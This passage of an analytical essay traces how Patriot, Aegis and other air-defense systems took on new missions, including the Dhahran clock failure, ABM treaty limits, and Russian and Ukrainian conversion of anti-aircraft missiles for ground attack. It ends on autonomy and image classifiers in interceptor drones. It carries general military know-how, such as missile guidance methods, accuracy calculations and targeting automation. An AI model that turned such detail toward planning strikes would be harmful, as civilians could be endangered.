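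Skeel found that the clock error alone does not fully explain the fatal failure. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are slow by nearly the same amount, the error cancels when the computer subtracts one from the other. But programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate way to convert the clock time, and they put it in only some of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it. After that update, the computer was subtracting a less accurate reading from a more accurate one, so the whole error remained.

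The engagement envelope did not limit how long the computer could run. The designers had assumed that batteries would keep moving, but in Saudi Arabia batteries generally stayed in permanent positions, and the software did not require crews to restart the computer. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock error to zero.

The Army had two weeks' warning. American commanders had declined to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared that the recorders would shut the system down. Israeli commanders used them, and on 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The system would lose track of a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Because the shift grows steadily with time, the Army could have calculated a limit of 20 hours, but it didn't. On 21 February its project office warned crews about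 "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed that no one would run a battery long enough for it to fail.

*Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, blames the disconnect between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. It says the Army did not make the corrected software a priority, but officials told GAO that arranging wartime transport caused the delay. The soldiers at Dhahran would not have needed the corrected software if they had been told to restart the system every eight hours.

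The Army later tested Patriot by running it continuously for long periods, and the system took on new kinds of targets. PAC-3 interceptors destroyed cruise missiles in tests starting in July 2000. Israel used Patriots against Hamas and Syrian drones in 2014, but they missed a small drone from Syria in 2016. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian Patriot battery intercepted a Kinzhal, a very fast, air-launched Russian missile, in May 2023.

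### Aegis, from ships to satellites

Engineers developed Aegis in the 1970s to defend ships against aircraft, anti-ship missiles, other ships and submarines. The Navy equips an Aegis ship to stop ballistic missiles by changing its computers and software and arming it with suitable interceptors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025). The main interceptor is the SM-3, which leaves the atmosphere and destroys a warhead by colliding with it.

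By the end of 2007, the SM-3 had hit its target in 13 of 15 attempts. The targets were all short-range missiles, except in one test whose details are classified. According to the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, this record was the main reason the government chose Aegis to intercept a failed American spy satellite, which was falling out of orbit with more than 1,000 pounds of toxic fuel aboard. The United States had no anti-satellite weapon suited to the task, according to an account quoted in Day's *Burning Frost, the view from the ground*. On 20 February 2008, the cruiser *Lake Erie* hit the satellite with an SM-3 at a height of about 240 km.

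The Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* says the satellite shot required only a change to the system's software, although other accounts say the missile was modified too. Lockheed Martin (2008), which makes Aegis, announced that its engineers would reverse the changes on the *Lake Erie* and on two destroyers that had taken part. The expansion of Aegis's mission was meant to be temporary, but people would still know that an Aegis ship could destroy a satellite.

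Supporters of missile defense drew broader conclusions from the shot. The Lexington Institute's *Finally, Missile Defense That Works* said it showed that missile defense had "come of age". Others suggested that the SM-3, with help from distant sensors, could back up the defense of the United States itself, as Defense Media Network reported. Hitting a satellite moving at about 7.8 km/s was impressive evidence of reach and accuracy, but much weaker evidence about defense against a surprise attack. A satellite follows a predictable orbit and releases no decoys, and the Navy had time to wait for calmer seas.

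Engineers had designed the newest SM-3 for missiles of shorter range than an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), but in 2017 Congress ordered a test of it against a simple ICBM. An interceptor fired from the destroyer *John Finn* hit the target in November 2020. GAO cautioned that the test took place under "highly favorable conditions", and the director of the Missile Defense Agency told Congress that it had shown "some potential limited capability". By then, the Pentagon had transferred 11 of the interceptors to the Navy for possible deployment.

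The test also changed where the ship's information came from. Controllers in Colorado combined data from satellites and other sensors and sent the result to the *John Finn*, which fired without access to the sensor data itself. The agency's director said using remote sensors can increase the area Aegis defends sevenfold. But a crew is less likely to notice a faulty track if it comes from a radar thousands of kilometers away.

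Aegis has also moved onto land. Aegis Ashore puts a version of a ship's radar, computers and launchers at a fixed site, with 24 SM-3s. The site in Romania became operational in 2016, and NATO declared another in Poland ready in 2024. They defend European territory against missiles from countries such as Iran, though Russia objects that the launchers could also fire attack missiles. On Guam, the Missile Defense Agency planned to spread the equipment around the hilly island and link Aegis fire control to Patriot and THAAD through an Army network. Plans for Golden Dome, the missile shield President Trump ordered for the United States in 2025, have also included Aegis.

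### Why the missions kept growing

Most of these changes were responses to a new threat, and existing equipment made them look cheap. The Navy already had the ships, radars and launchers, so it could add ballistic missile defense by paying for software and a new interceptor instead of a whole new system. Reusing equipment this way is often sensible, but it also carries over old assumptions that the price doesn't reflect, such as the expectation that Patriot would run for only a few hours at a time.

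New missions are also hard to hand off. A ship defending land against ballistic missiles has to stay in the area from which it can intercept them, which Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, called "a tiny little box". In 2018 the Navy had six ships on this duty and another 18 at various stages of preparing to relieve them, and Richardson wanted land-based systems to take over. In 2021 his successor tried to hand over Aegis Ashore too, but no other service had agreed to run it. Meanwhile, the number of Aegis ships able to stop ballistic missiles rose from 38 in 2018 to 49 in late 2023, and the Missile Defense Agency planned for 69 by 2030.

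The Navy had its own reasons to keep the ballistic missile defense mission. Bryan McGrath, a retired destroyer captain, pointed out that the mission helped justify the number of large warships, and that the Navy would need fewer without it. The work had also brought in money for better radars and software.

### A treaty limit on speed

The United States and Russia once tried to agree on some limits to what missile defenses could do. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defenses against strategic missiles, the long-range weapons that each side could use to destroy the other. It allowed defenses against shorter-range missiles, but neither side could give them the ability to counter strategic missiles or test them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined none of these terms, and by the 1990s the United States was developing interceptors that came close to what it prohibited.

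In September 1997, the two countries, joined by Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, signed agreements that set numerical limits. Interceptors with speeds of up to 3 km/s were acceptable as long as nobody tested them against a target faster than 5 km/s or with a range over 3,500 km. The same limits on targets applied to faster interceptors, but each country would judge for itself whether those interceptors complied with the treaty.

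The two target limits describe nearly the same missile. Ignoring air resistance, the lowest launch speed *v* that carries a missile a distance *D* around an Earth of radius *R* is given by

*v*² = 2*gR* × *s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* = sin(*D*/2*R*)

with the angle in radians. For 3,500 km, *v* is about 5.2 km/s. For 10,000 km, a typical distance for an ICBM, it is about 7.2 km/s. The gap between them left room to test against most regional missiles while staying well clear of strategic ones.

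Limiting test targets also made the agreements easier to check. Each side could watch the other's test flights with satellites and radars, but neither could read the other's software. A system might still have some untested ability against strategic missiles, though a government would take a great risk by relying on it in a nuclear war.

The two target limits match those in the Defense Science Board's *Theater Missile Defense* (1996), a report for the US defense secretary. The board preferred them to limits on the interceptors themselves, which it thought would badly weaken defenses against countries other than Russia. It complained that program managers were so careful to avoid any possible treaty violation that they treated numbers meant to trigger a review as ceilings on performance. Against some threats, the restrictions could reduce the defended area more than tenfold. The complaint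 is good evidence that the treaty held designers back, and the Navy program that became Aegis ballistic missile defense was among those affected.

The agreements never came into force. Russia ratified them in 2000, but President Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed the ABM Treaty itself. President George W. Bush wanted a defense against long-range missiles from countries such as North Korea. In December 2001, he gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty, and the agreements lapsed with the treaty in June 2002. The *John Finn*'s ICBM target in 2020 would have broken the agreements' limits on targets.

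### Growth that people chose and tested

People can widen a defensive system's limits without losing control of them, and they ordered most of these expansions openly, for reasons they could defend. A Patriot that could engage only aircraft would have been useless against Scuds, and keeping it in semi-automatic mode would have left crews too little time. An Aegis limited to its original mission could not have engaged the Iranian ballistic missiles heading for Israel in April 2024, when two American destroyers used SM-3s in combat for the first time.

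The Navy also tested Aegis in small steps. The Congressional Research Service lists about 40 successful SM-3 tests since 2002 and nine failures. In a February 2020 test, the Army fired two PAC-3s using tracking data from THAAD. Both missed because a software error kept their seekers from looking for the target, but the Army repeated the test successfully in October. Like the Dhahran failure, the misses came from software that did not work properly in a new role, but they happened on a test range and killed nobody.

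Governments also sometimes decide against expanding these systems. Japan canceled two planned Aegis Ashore sites in 2020 because of rising costs and technical problems, and ordered two more ships instead.

The case for expanding a system's missions is therefore strong where people have tested the system under the conditions of its new mission. It is weaker for Patriot's automatic mode, which the Army first advised against and then came to rely on after one war with disputed results. Even for Aegis, the Pentagon's testing office reported in January 2024 that flight tests and simulations had not covered every expected type of threat or size of attack.

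## Defensive missiles used for attack

Most of the new missions Aegis and Patriot took on were still defensive, because they were meant to stop weapons heading for something the crew was protecting. Armed forces have also fired air defense missiles at cities, troops and ships.

### Target and purpose

A crew uses a missile *defensively* when it fires at something that is attacking, or about to attack, what the crew protects, in order to stop the attack. It uses the missile *offensively* when the target poses no such immediate threat and the aim is to destroy it or weaken the enemy. These definitions depend on the target and the purpose, so the same type of missile can be used either way.

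At disarmament conferences between the world wars, delegates spent much of their time trying to classify weapons themselves as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at".

International-relations scholars returned to the problem in the 1970s and 1980s because of the *security dilemma*, in which one country arms to protect itself, its neighbors feel less safe, and they arm too. Much of the dilemma would disappear if countries could protect themselves with weapons that were useless for attack. The scholars found few such weapons, because a weapon's effect depends on the plan it is part of. Anti-aircraft missiles can support an offensive even though they have to wait for aircraft to come to them and each shot is defensive. In October 1973, Egypt fired missiles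 at Israeli jets to protect the troops attacking across the Suez Canal, and the attack would have been impossible without the missiles.

Hardware can sometimes limit a weapon to defense. Before the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson wanted merchant ships to carry guns only at the stern, so that they could fire at a pursuer but not start a fight. An air defense missile is harder to restrict this way because it needs much the same abilities as a weapon for destroying buildings. It has to be fast, steer itself, and either carry an explosive or hit very hard.

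### Russia's S-300 and S-400 missiles

The S-300 and the newer S-400 are Russia's nearest equivalents to Patriot. Russia began firing S-300 missiles at Ukrainian cities in 2022, and at first this required little or no new equipment. EMPR's *Russia's S-400 Arsenal* (2026) reports that three Russian regiments had practiced shooting at ground targets in 2011, and that the Russian military said all five missiles hit their targets. The War Zone's *Russia Now Firing S-300 Surface-To-Air Missiles At Land Targets In Ukraine* reports that Belarus also tested its S-300s against ground targets in 2011.

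Britain's Ministry of Defence called this a "secondary ground attack mode" and attributed its use to critical shortages of proper ground-attack missiles, according to Ukrinform's *UK's Defence Ministry*. In Forces News' *Why is Russia using surface-to-air missiles to hit ground targets?*, Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, considered that conclusion premature. He said the targets might not have been worth a precision missile, or an S-300 might have been the best weapon nearby.

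The exact guidance method is secret, but EMPR describes the likely one, in which a ground radar tracks the missile and corrects its course by radio. Once the missile drops below the radar's horizon, it continues by *inertial guidance*, estimating its position from its own motion. Oleg Katkov, editor of the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, told The Kyiv Independent that, according to Soviet data, the method is effective only to about 40 km.

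The horizon formula given earlier shows part of the reason. A radar antenna 25 meters up could follow a missile 40 km away down to about 22 meters above the ground, but it would lose a missile 200 km away at about 1,900 meters. Errors in measuring direction also matter more with distance, since a tenth of a degree puts the missile 70 meters off at 40 km and 350 meters off at 200 km.

On 30 September 2022, Russia fired 16 S-300 missiles at the city of Zaporizhzhia and its outskirts. Four struck the area of a car market and a civilian convoy, killing 32 people.

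By 2026, Russia was also rebuilding the missiles. The RM-48U began as a practice target for air defense crews, made from S-300 and S-400 missiles at the end of their service life. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ballistic 'Frankenstein'* (2026), the strike version carries a 199-kilogram warhead and can fly up to 400 km. Most of the ones Russia fires combine inertial guidance with satellite navigation, so they don't need the ground radar. UNN's *Russia has up to 17 converted S-400 launchers for strikes on Ukraine* (2026) reports that Russia has formed special units with up to 17 modified S-400 launchers to fire them, though how these differ from ordinary launchers is not publicly known.

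More than half of the 228 ballistic and hypersonic missiles that Russia fired at Ukraine in July and early August 2026 were RM-48U training missiles, according to Ukrainian prosecutors cited in *Russia adapts a training missile to lead its ballistic onslaught of Ukraine* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026). The prosecutors said that RM-48Us miss by about 300 meters on average. They concluded that one had hit a railway platform near Kyiv on 5 August, in a barrage that killed eight people. Russia said it had struck a logistics center storing drone parts. Reuters could not verify the Ukrainian findings.

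### Ukraine's S-200 missiles

Ukraine has done something similar with the S-200, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile that weighs about seven tonnes. Ukraine's defense ministry declared the system obsolete in 2013. In August 2023, RBC-Ukraine reported that, according to British intelligence, Ukraine was apparently using the retired missile to attack ground targets. Russia had been saying the same, but Ukraine had not commented. *Ukrainian intelligence release footage showing S-200 missile strikes on Russians* (Hubina, 2025) describes the first official footage, which shows crews loading, fueling and launching the missiles.

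The footage establishes that the attacks happened, but Ukraine has not published what it altered. An ordinary S-200 homes on radar energy that a ground station bounces off the target. This works against an aircraft in open sky but not against one building among many, so the missile must be guided some other way. Army Recognition thinks Ukraine probably added satellite and inertial guidance and modified the launchers. According to The War Zone's *Our Best Look At Ukraine's Reactivated S-200 Long-Range Surface-To-Air Missiles In Action*, claims that S-200s without such guidance can hit something as small as a bridge deserve caution.

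Conversions like this have happened before. South Korea developed its first ballistic missile from the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile of the 1950s. The Houthis converted the S-75, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, into a weapon they fired at Saudi Arabia.

### Patriot ambushes

On 13 May 2023, at least four Russian aircraft went down in Russia's Bryansk region, near the Ukrainian border. Ukraine's air force later said a Patriot battery had shot them down. Colonel Rosanna Clemente of the US Army said in 2024 that Ukraine had also used a Patriot to ambush an A-50, a Russian radar plane, that January.

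Patriot could engage aircraft from the beginning, so Ukraine did not need to alter the missile for ambushes. In an ambush, a crew hides its battery near the front and waits for an aircraft to come within range, instead of using the battery to guard a city or an airfield.

Whether these ambushes count as attacks is debatable. Russian jets often release guided bombs at Ukraine from inside Russia, so shooting down a jet over Bryansk can be defensive even though Bryansk is in Russia. The A-50 carries no bombs, but it helps other aircraft and air defenses find their targets. An ambush could be meant to stop the next raid, to weaken Russia's air force over the long term, or both. An outside observer cannot tell which from the wreckage.

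### Standard missiles against ships

The US Navy has used anti-aircraft missiles against ships for decades. On 18 April 1988, two American warships in the Persian Gulf hit the Iranian missile boat *Joshan* with Standard missiles, the same family of interceptors that Aegis uses.

The SM-6, the newest member of the family in wide use, entered service in 2013 to stop aircraft and cruise missiles. In a January 2016 test, a destroyer fired one at a retired American frigate, the *Reuben James*, which sank. Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the anti-ship role the following month. The Army has since bought a truck-carried launcher, Typhon, that can fire SM-6s at surface targets.

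The SM-6 carries its own radar, so it can find a ship beyond the horizon of the vessel that launched it. Its warhead weighs about 64 kilograms, compared with roughly 450 for a Tomahawk, the Navy's main land-attack cruise missile. The Navy accepts the smaller warhead because a ship has a fixed number of launch tubes, and with a missile that works against aircraft, missiles and ships, the captain doesn't have to guess months ahead which threat will appear. But each SM-6 fired at a ship leaves one fewer for air defense.

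### The Mk 41 launcher

Aegis ships fire their interceptors from the Mk 41, a block of vertical tubes that can also hold Tomahawks. Aegis Ashore uses a version of the same launcher on land, which led to a long dispute over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

The 1987 treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, or launchers for them. It did not cover ships, so a Mk 41 launcher that could fire Tomahawks was legal at sea but would have been illegal in Romania. Russia argued that the Romanian site violated the treaty. The United States replied in 2017 that Aegis Ashore lacked the software, fire control hardware and support equipment needed to launch a Tomahawk. Russia had a motive for the accusation, because the United States was accusing it of deploying a banned cruise missile.

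The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, citing that missile. Sixteen days later, it launched a cruise missile from the ground on an island off California, and the missile flew more than 500 km. The Pentagon confirmed that the launcher was a Mk 41 but said the system was not the same as the one in Romania, which it still described as unable to fire Tomahawks.

The test proved that the United States could fire a cruise missile from a Mk 41 launcher on land. This made the American assurance less comforting to Russia, although it did not prove that the Romanian site could fire one. If the site lacked only software and supporting equipment, the United States could add them, and nobody outside the program knew how long that would take.

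An SM-3 is about 6.6 meters long, while a Tomahawk with its booster is about 6.3 meters long and no wider, so any cell that fits the interceptor also fits the cruise missile. If 4 of a site's 24 cells held Tomahawks, inspectors who opened 12 at random would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. But they would learn only what was in the cells that day. To check the software, they would have to read highly classified American military code and then make sure nobody replaced it after they left.

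A confidential American proposal, which the Spanish newspaper *El País* published in February 2022, dealt only with the Tomahawk missiles. The United States offered to discuss letting Russia confirm that there were none at the sites in Romania and Poland, in return for similar access to two Russian bases. Russia invaded Ukraine that month, and the idea went no further.

### Bounds on use and bounds on capability

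The Mk 41 dispute depended on the difference between two kinds of limit. A *bound on use* consists of orders, software settings or the weapon's placement. A *bound on capability* comes from the weapon's physical design, such as its range, warhead and seeker.

| Case | What people changed | Bound that gave way |
|---|---|---|
| S-300, 2022 | The target, and perhaps the guidance of some missiles | Mainly use |
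| RM-48U, 2026 | Guidance, warhead and launchers | Capability |
| S-200, 2023 onward | Probably guidance and launchers | Capability |
| Patriot ambushes | The battery's position and purpose | Use |
| SM-6, 2016 | The permitted targets, and probably software | Mainly use |
| Mk 41 on land, 2019 | The missile, software and support equipment | Both |

Software counts here as a bound on use because people can replace it without rebuilding the weapon. Writing and testing new software may take years, but installing it on every launcher can be quick. An order can change in minutes. A bound on capability usually takes longer to remove, since someone has to design new parts, make them and fit them to each missile.

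Those who favor physical limits can reply that these conversions mostly produced poor weapons. Justin Crump, a former British Army officer who runs a risk consultancy, called ground attacks with S-300s "a wasteful use of these missiles", according to The Ghana Report's *Why is Russia using air defence missiles in ground attacks?*. The missiles' warheads scatter fragments to destroy aircraft, and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought they were unlikely to penetrate hardened structures.

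The prosecutors' figure of 300 meters shows how much inaccuracy can cost. If misses follow a bell curve in every direction and average *m*, the chance that one missile lands within a distance *r* of its aim point is

1 − exp(−π*r*² / 4*m*²)

A missile that misses by an average of 300 meters is a poor choice for destroying a bunker. Its chance of landing within 30 meters of the target is about 0.8 percent, so Russia would need to fire about 290 of them for a 90 percent chance that at least one landed that close. With an average miss of 30 meters, three missiles would be enough.

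But the same formula predicts that nearly all of those inaccurate missiles will land within a kilometer of their aim points, and in a city that whole area may be full of people. The missile's physical design therefore limits the danger to bunkers much more than the danger to civilians, and poor accuracy makes a strike aimed at a warehouse more likely to hit a railway platform.

Repurposing a missile is also less wasteful than it looks when the missile has reached the end of its service life. Kaushal told Reuters that RM-48Us let Russia save its better missiles for the winter and drain Ukraine's remaining interceptors. According to Ukrainian data, Russia fired 38 Iskanders, its main short-range ballistic missiles, in July, down from more than 100 in June. Ukraine can't safely assume that an incoming RM-48U will miss or that it carries no warhead, so it must either use a scarce Patriot interceptor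 on each one or risk a hit.

Removing a bound on capability tends to leave traces. Ukrainian intelligence has reported on the RM-48U's factories, launchers and firing units, and estimates that Russia made more than 200 of the missiles in 2025 and planned over 480 for 2026. Such warnings are useful only until the missiles are in stock. Russia fired 14 in May 2026, 10 in June and 87 in July, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia increasingly using repurposed S-400 training missiles to bombard Ukraine*. Because hundreds had already been built, Russia needed only new orders to fire more than eight times as many in July as in June.

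## Counter-drone interceptors that search for targets

Russia attacks Ukraine with far more drones than ballistic missiles. In April 2026 it launched 6,663 drones, an average of 222 a night, according to Defense News' *NATO nations size up an interceptor drone bazaar* (2026). Patriots are too scarce and expensive to fire at so many cheap drones. Machine guns are cheap enough, but the newest drones often fly too high and fast for them. Faster drones can cut a mobile gun crew's reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola's *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (2026). In *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses*, Hürriyet Daily News describes a crew near Kyiv that repeatedly watched jet-powered drones pass beyond the reach of its heavy machine guns in one night.

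More than a dozen AI-guided gun turrets near Kyiv fire clouds of shrapnel at jet drones on their final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026). Turrets can't cover a whole country, so defenders have turned to *interceptor drones*, small uncrewed aircraft that chase another drone and ram it or explode beside it. Ukraine's commander in chief said they destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones in May 2026, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors* (2026).

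### Who picks the target

The US Army's Coyote, made by Raytheon, is a small jet-powered interceptor that costs roughly $100,000. A ground radar finds the drone, the crew decides to attack it, and the Coyote homes in with its own seeker near the end of its flight. Anduril's Roadrunner costs more but can land and fly again, so a crew can launch it toward an uncertain track and call it back.

Merops is an American interceptor system that Ukraine has used since 2024. Soldiers fly the interceptor with a game controller, but it can also find and follow small drones with its own sensors, even under jamming, according to Grey Dynamics' *U.S. MEROPS*. Each interceptor costs $15,000. The U.S. Army bought 13,000 in eight days after Iran began attacking American positions in February 2026, Defense News reports. At that price, the purchase comes to $195 million, about the price of 50 Patriot interceptors.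 An Army article, Hepburn's *G‑TEAD Delivers Rapid Counter‑Drone Capability to NATO's Eastern Flank* (2026), confirms that thousands went to the Middle East.

Ukrainian interceptors are cheaper still, typically $1,000 to $3,000. The pilot of a Sting, one such interceptor, steers it using video from its camera. razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* gives the Sting's price as $2,500 and credits it with intercepting more than 3,900 drones since May 2025.

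MaXon Systems, a Kyiv company, has automated more of the process. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026) describes three stages. The operator presses a button, and the interceptor takes off and climbs to a set height. The operator then selects a target on a radar display, and the interceptor flies to it without a pilot. On the final approach, software recognizes the Shahed and steers into it. The operator can cancel the attack at any time, according to UNITED24 Media's *Brave1 tech automates 95 percent of Shahed drone interceptions*.

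| Interceptor | Approximate price | Scale | Who picks the target | What is automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote | $100,000 | Army planned to buy about 6,000 in 2025–2029 | The crew | Guidance after launch |
| Roadrunner | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | Pentagon ordered over 500 in 2024 | The crew | Most of the flight |
| Merops | $15,000 | Army bought 13,000 in early 2026 | The crew | Following a drone with its sensors |
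| Sting | $2,500 | Over 3,900 reported kills | The pilot | At most the final approach |
| Bullet | $1,000–3,000, the usual Ukrainian range | 3,296 claimed kills in February 2026 | The operator | The final approach |
| MaXon | $3,500 | Early production | The operator | Launch, flight and final approach |

The kill counts may be unreliable. The Bullet's manufacturer claims nearly as many kills for one model in February as Ukraine's commander in chief reported for all interceptors in May.

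Ukraine's defense minister said MaXon's technology automates 95 percent of the interception process. The remaining 5 percent includes the choice of target, which matters more for safety than all the automated flying. The company's own figure of "90 to 95 percent" refers to autonomous interceptions in which pilots made only minor corrections. Neither figure measures the share of targets the system identified correctly.

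### Four measures of hunting

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, distinguishes weapons that home on a target from weapons that hunt for one. A hunting weapon can *loiter*, or stay over an area while it searches. Since a weapon can do this for a minute or a day, it helps to measure how far it has moved from point defense toward hunting:

- *Area searched*: the area in which it may find a target that nobody has pointed out to it.
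- *Time aloft*: how long it can fly after launch.
- *Breadth of target class*: how many kinds of object it may attack.
- *Time since the last human decision*: how long ago a person approved the target or, if nobody did, launched the weapon or switched on its automatic mode.

The size of the area a weapon searches can make a large difference on its own. In 2003 the US Army fired Sense and Destroy Armor, an artillery shell that released two submunitions on parachutes. Each scanned a circle about 150 meters across, or 0.018 square kilometers, and fired at a vehicle inside it. LOCAAS, a flying munition that Pentagon leaders declined to field, could search about 160 square kilometers, roughly 9,000 times as much. Both weapons picked which vehicles to attack, but LOCAAS would have passed over far more vehicles that its users had never considered.

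The next table compares four weapons. Zirka is a Ukrainian interceptor drone that recognizes targets with a camera (El Español, *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial*, 2026). Harpy is an Israeli munition that loiters until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

| Measure | Phalanx in automatic | Coyote | Zirka, first version | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | A few kilometers around the ship | Very little; a ground radar guides it to one track | Up to about 1 km from its camera | A region, along a flight of up to 500 km |
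| Time aloft | Seconds, for its shells | A minute or two | About 20 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Target class | Anything that passes three tests of motion | The drone the crew chose | Drones, especially Shahed types | Radars of listed types |
| Time since the last human decision | Up to hours | A minute or two | Usually under a minute | Up to about 2.5 hours |

Americans for Responsible Innovation lists both Phalanx and Harpy as weapons that can engage targets without a person firing each shot. Both can operate for hours without a new human decision, but Phalanx stays on its ship, while Harpy can travel far from anyone who might notice a mistake. Harpy's restriction to radars, which few civilians operate, partly offsets this risk.

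Zirka's small search area depends largely on how its crew uses it. Suppose its camera has a 60-degree field of view and detects drones up to 1 km away. When the crew directs it to a radar track, it searches about half a square kilometer around that track. If it instead roamed for 20 minutes at 340 km/h, it would fly 113 km and search a strip about 1 km wide, or about 113 square kilometers. Suppose also that there is one harmless aircraft or drone in every 100 square kilometers, and the software mistakes 5 percent of them for targets. It would find a false target about once in 3,800 directed flights but once in 18 roaming ones. The hardware and software would be the same in both cases, so an order could remove the limit on search area.

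### How a learned classifier differs from a rule

Phalanx uses tests of speed and heading that engineers wrote, while Zirka uses an *image classifier*, a program that learns from labeled pictures. During training, a computer adjusts a very large number of values inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained program scores each new image, and the system reports a drone if the score passes a threshold. Zirka runs its classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card.

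Helicopters and light planes can fly as slowly as a Shahed, so a speed rule cannot separate them from it. A learned classifier can, because a Shahed has a triangular wing and no rotor. Used this way, machine learning could narrow the engagement envelope.

The drawback of using an image classifier to identify targets is that nobody can write down exactly where the envelope ends. An inspector can test Phalanx's minimum speed with an object just below it and reasonably infer that the gun won't fire at slower objects either. But a color image 640 pixels square contains more than 1.2 million numbers, and the classifier's output may depend on any combination of them. If it correctly rejects a helicopter at noon, an inspector can't infer that it will reject the same helicopter at dusk or behind thin cloud. Testers can estimate an error rate from thousands of pictures, but the estimate applies only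 to conditions like those in the pictures.

Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms in video. At 30 images per second, a classifier that wrongly reports a drone in one image out of 10,000 will do so about every five and a half minutes. Requiring five detections in a row would remove nearly all random errors but fewer of the errors caused by birds, because a bird that looks like a drone in one image will probably look like one in the next four.

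A picture also shows what an object is but often not whose it is. The United States modeled its LUCAS attack drone on the Shahed, so a classifier trained on Shahed shapes might well accept LUCAS as a target too.

The Pentagon's directive requires autonomous weapons to be explainable to the people responsible for them. Deveraux calls this ambitious for machine learning and suggests that policy may have to rely more on audits after the fact. Such audits can find the cause of a mistake, but only after the weapon has done harm. He also quotes his colleague Anthony Pfaff, who thinks explainability probably matters more than accuracy in targeting because it lets commanders assess the risk and adjust their controls. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) treats weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions as a distinct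 subset of autonomous weapons, which is reasonable because learned classifiers are hard to check.

### Lasers on the Texas border

On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), according to members of Congress quoted in *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026). Their account, given after officials had notified them, is the public evidence for the drone's ownership. The Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) confirmed in a joint statement that the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace.

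Two weeks earlier, CBP had fired an anti-drone laser near El Paso. TWZ's *Airspace closure over laser weapon use* (2026) cites multiple reports that the target was a Mylar balloon, while Funk and Toropin write that the laser hit nothing. CBP had not coordinated with the FAA, which closed the airspace around the city for several hours.

If these accounts are right, the incidents involved different errors. CBP mistook a balloon for a drone, and a good image classifier might have prevented that. The military correctly recognized a drone but was wrong about whose it was. It could have learned this from a shared flight schedule or a phone call. None of these reports suggests that software chose either target.

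A laser destroys a drone by heating it, usually for several seconds. It works only over a short distance in clear air, which makes it a point defense. But it doesn't run out of ammunition, so it lacks one of the dependable limits on a gun or missile battery. Its beam can also continue past the target toward other aircraft.

Mistakes could become common if agencies used such weapons routinely. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 meters of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. If crews wrongly fired at one in 10,000 of those drones, they would make nearly three mistakes in six months.

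### Deveraux's rules for autonomous weapons

Deveraux thinks the usual debate pays too much attention to what an operator can do in the last seconds before a strike. People design a weapon, choose its mission and decide when and where to activate it, so in his view a human is always in the loop. He wants the Pentagon to define good human judgment mainly by what happens before activation, through four requirements:

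- *Certification*: trained and tested people plan and run the mission.
- *Authority*: a commander at a suitable level approves it in an order.
- *Restrictions*: the order limits the targets, area and duration.
- *Accountability*: the force investigates mistakes and shares the lessons, perhaps in a database like the one for aviation accidents.

He applies them to three imagined missions. One is a coordinated attack, in which weapons search areas where the enemy may be hiding command posts or rocket launchers and strike what they find. Another is a "drone bubble", in which small drones fly around troops or an important site and ram enemy drones. The commander decides when the operator may activate the drones and where they may fly, and the operator supervises them on a tablet. If the unit comes under attack, the commander can let the drones continue without supervision so that the operator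 can join the fight.

The third mission is terrain denial by an "aerial minefield", in which loitering munitions watch an area or supply route and attack vehicles there. The munitions might be allowed to attack only tracked or armored vehicles, or groups of at least three. Operators could switch them off to let civilians through, which they can't do with ordinary buried mines.

These requirements would improve on an order that only required "appropriate" judgment, a word Deveraux finds nearly two dozen times in the Pentagon's short directive. Limits on area and duration are especially useful because they don't depend on the classifier. Target restrictions vary more in quality, since few civilians drive tracked armored vehicles but three trucks on a road could be an aid convoy.

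The drone bubble is harder to justify. Deveraux expects the first such weapons to stay far from friendly forces and civilians, but the drones in a protective bubble have to fly above friendly forces. Supervision would also end when the fighting became most confused. He acknowledges that the drones may have trouble telling friend from foe, particularly if the enemy uses electronic countermeasures.

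Accountability would be difficult in the aerial minefield because commanders can't investigate mistakes they don't know about, and Deveraux says a strike could happen without anyone knowing. He proposes follow-up surveillance, but the mission might be deep in enemy territory because other aircraft can't safely go there.

Deveraux argues more broadly that planning by trained staff should count as enough human judgment to launch the weapon. That is reasonable for a small area and a short time, when the planners can foresee most of what the weapon will meet, but less so as the area or time grows. He also concedes that people supervising today's protective systems may trust the machine too much or lack time to intervene. This is a reason to plan better, but it doesn't show that planning can replace the missing supervision.

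### Whether autonomy is widening

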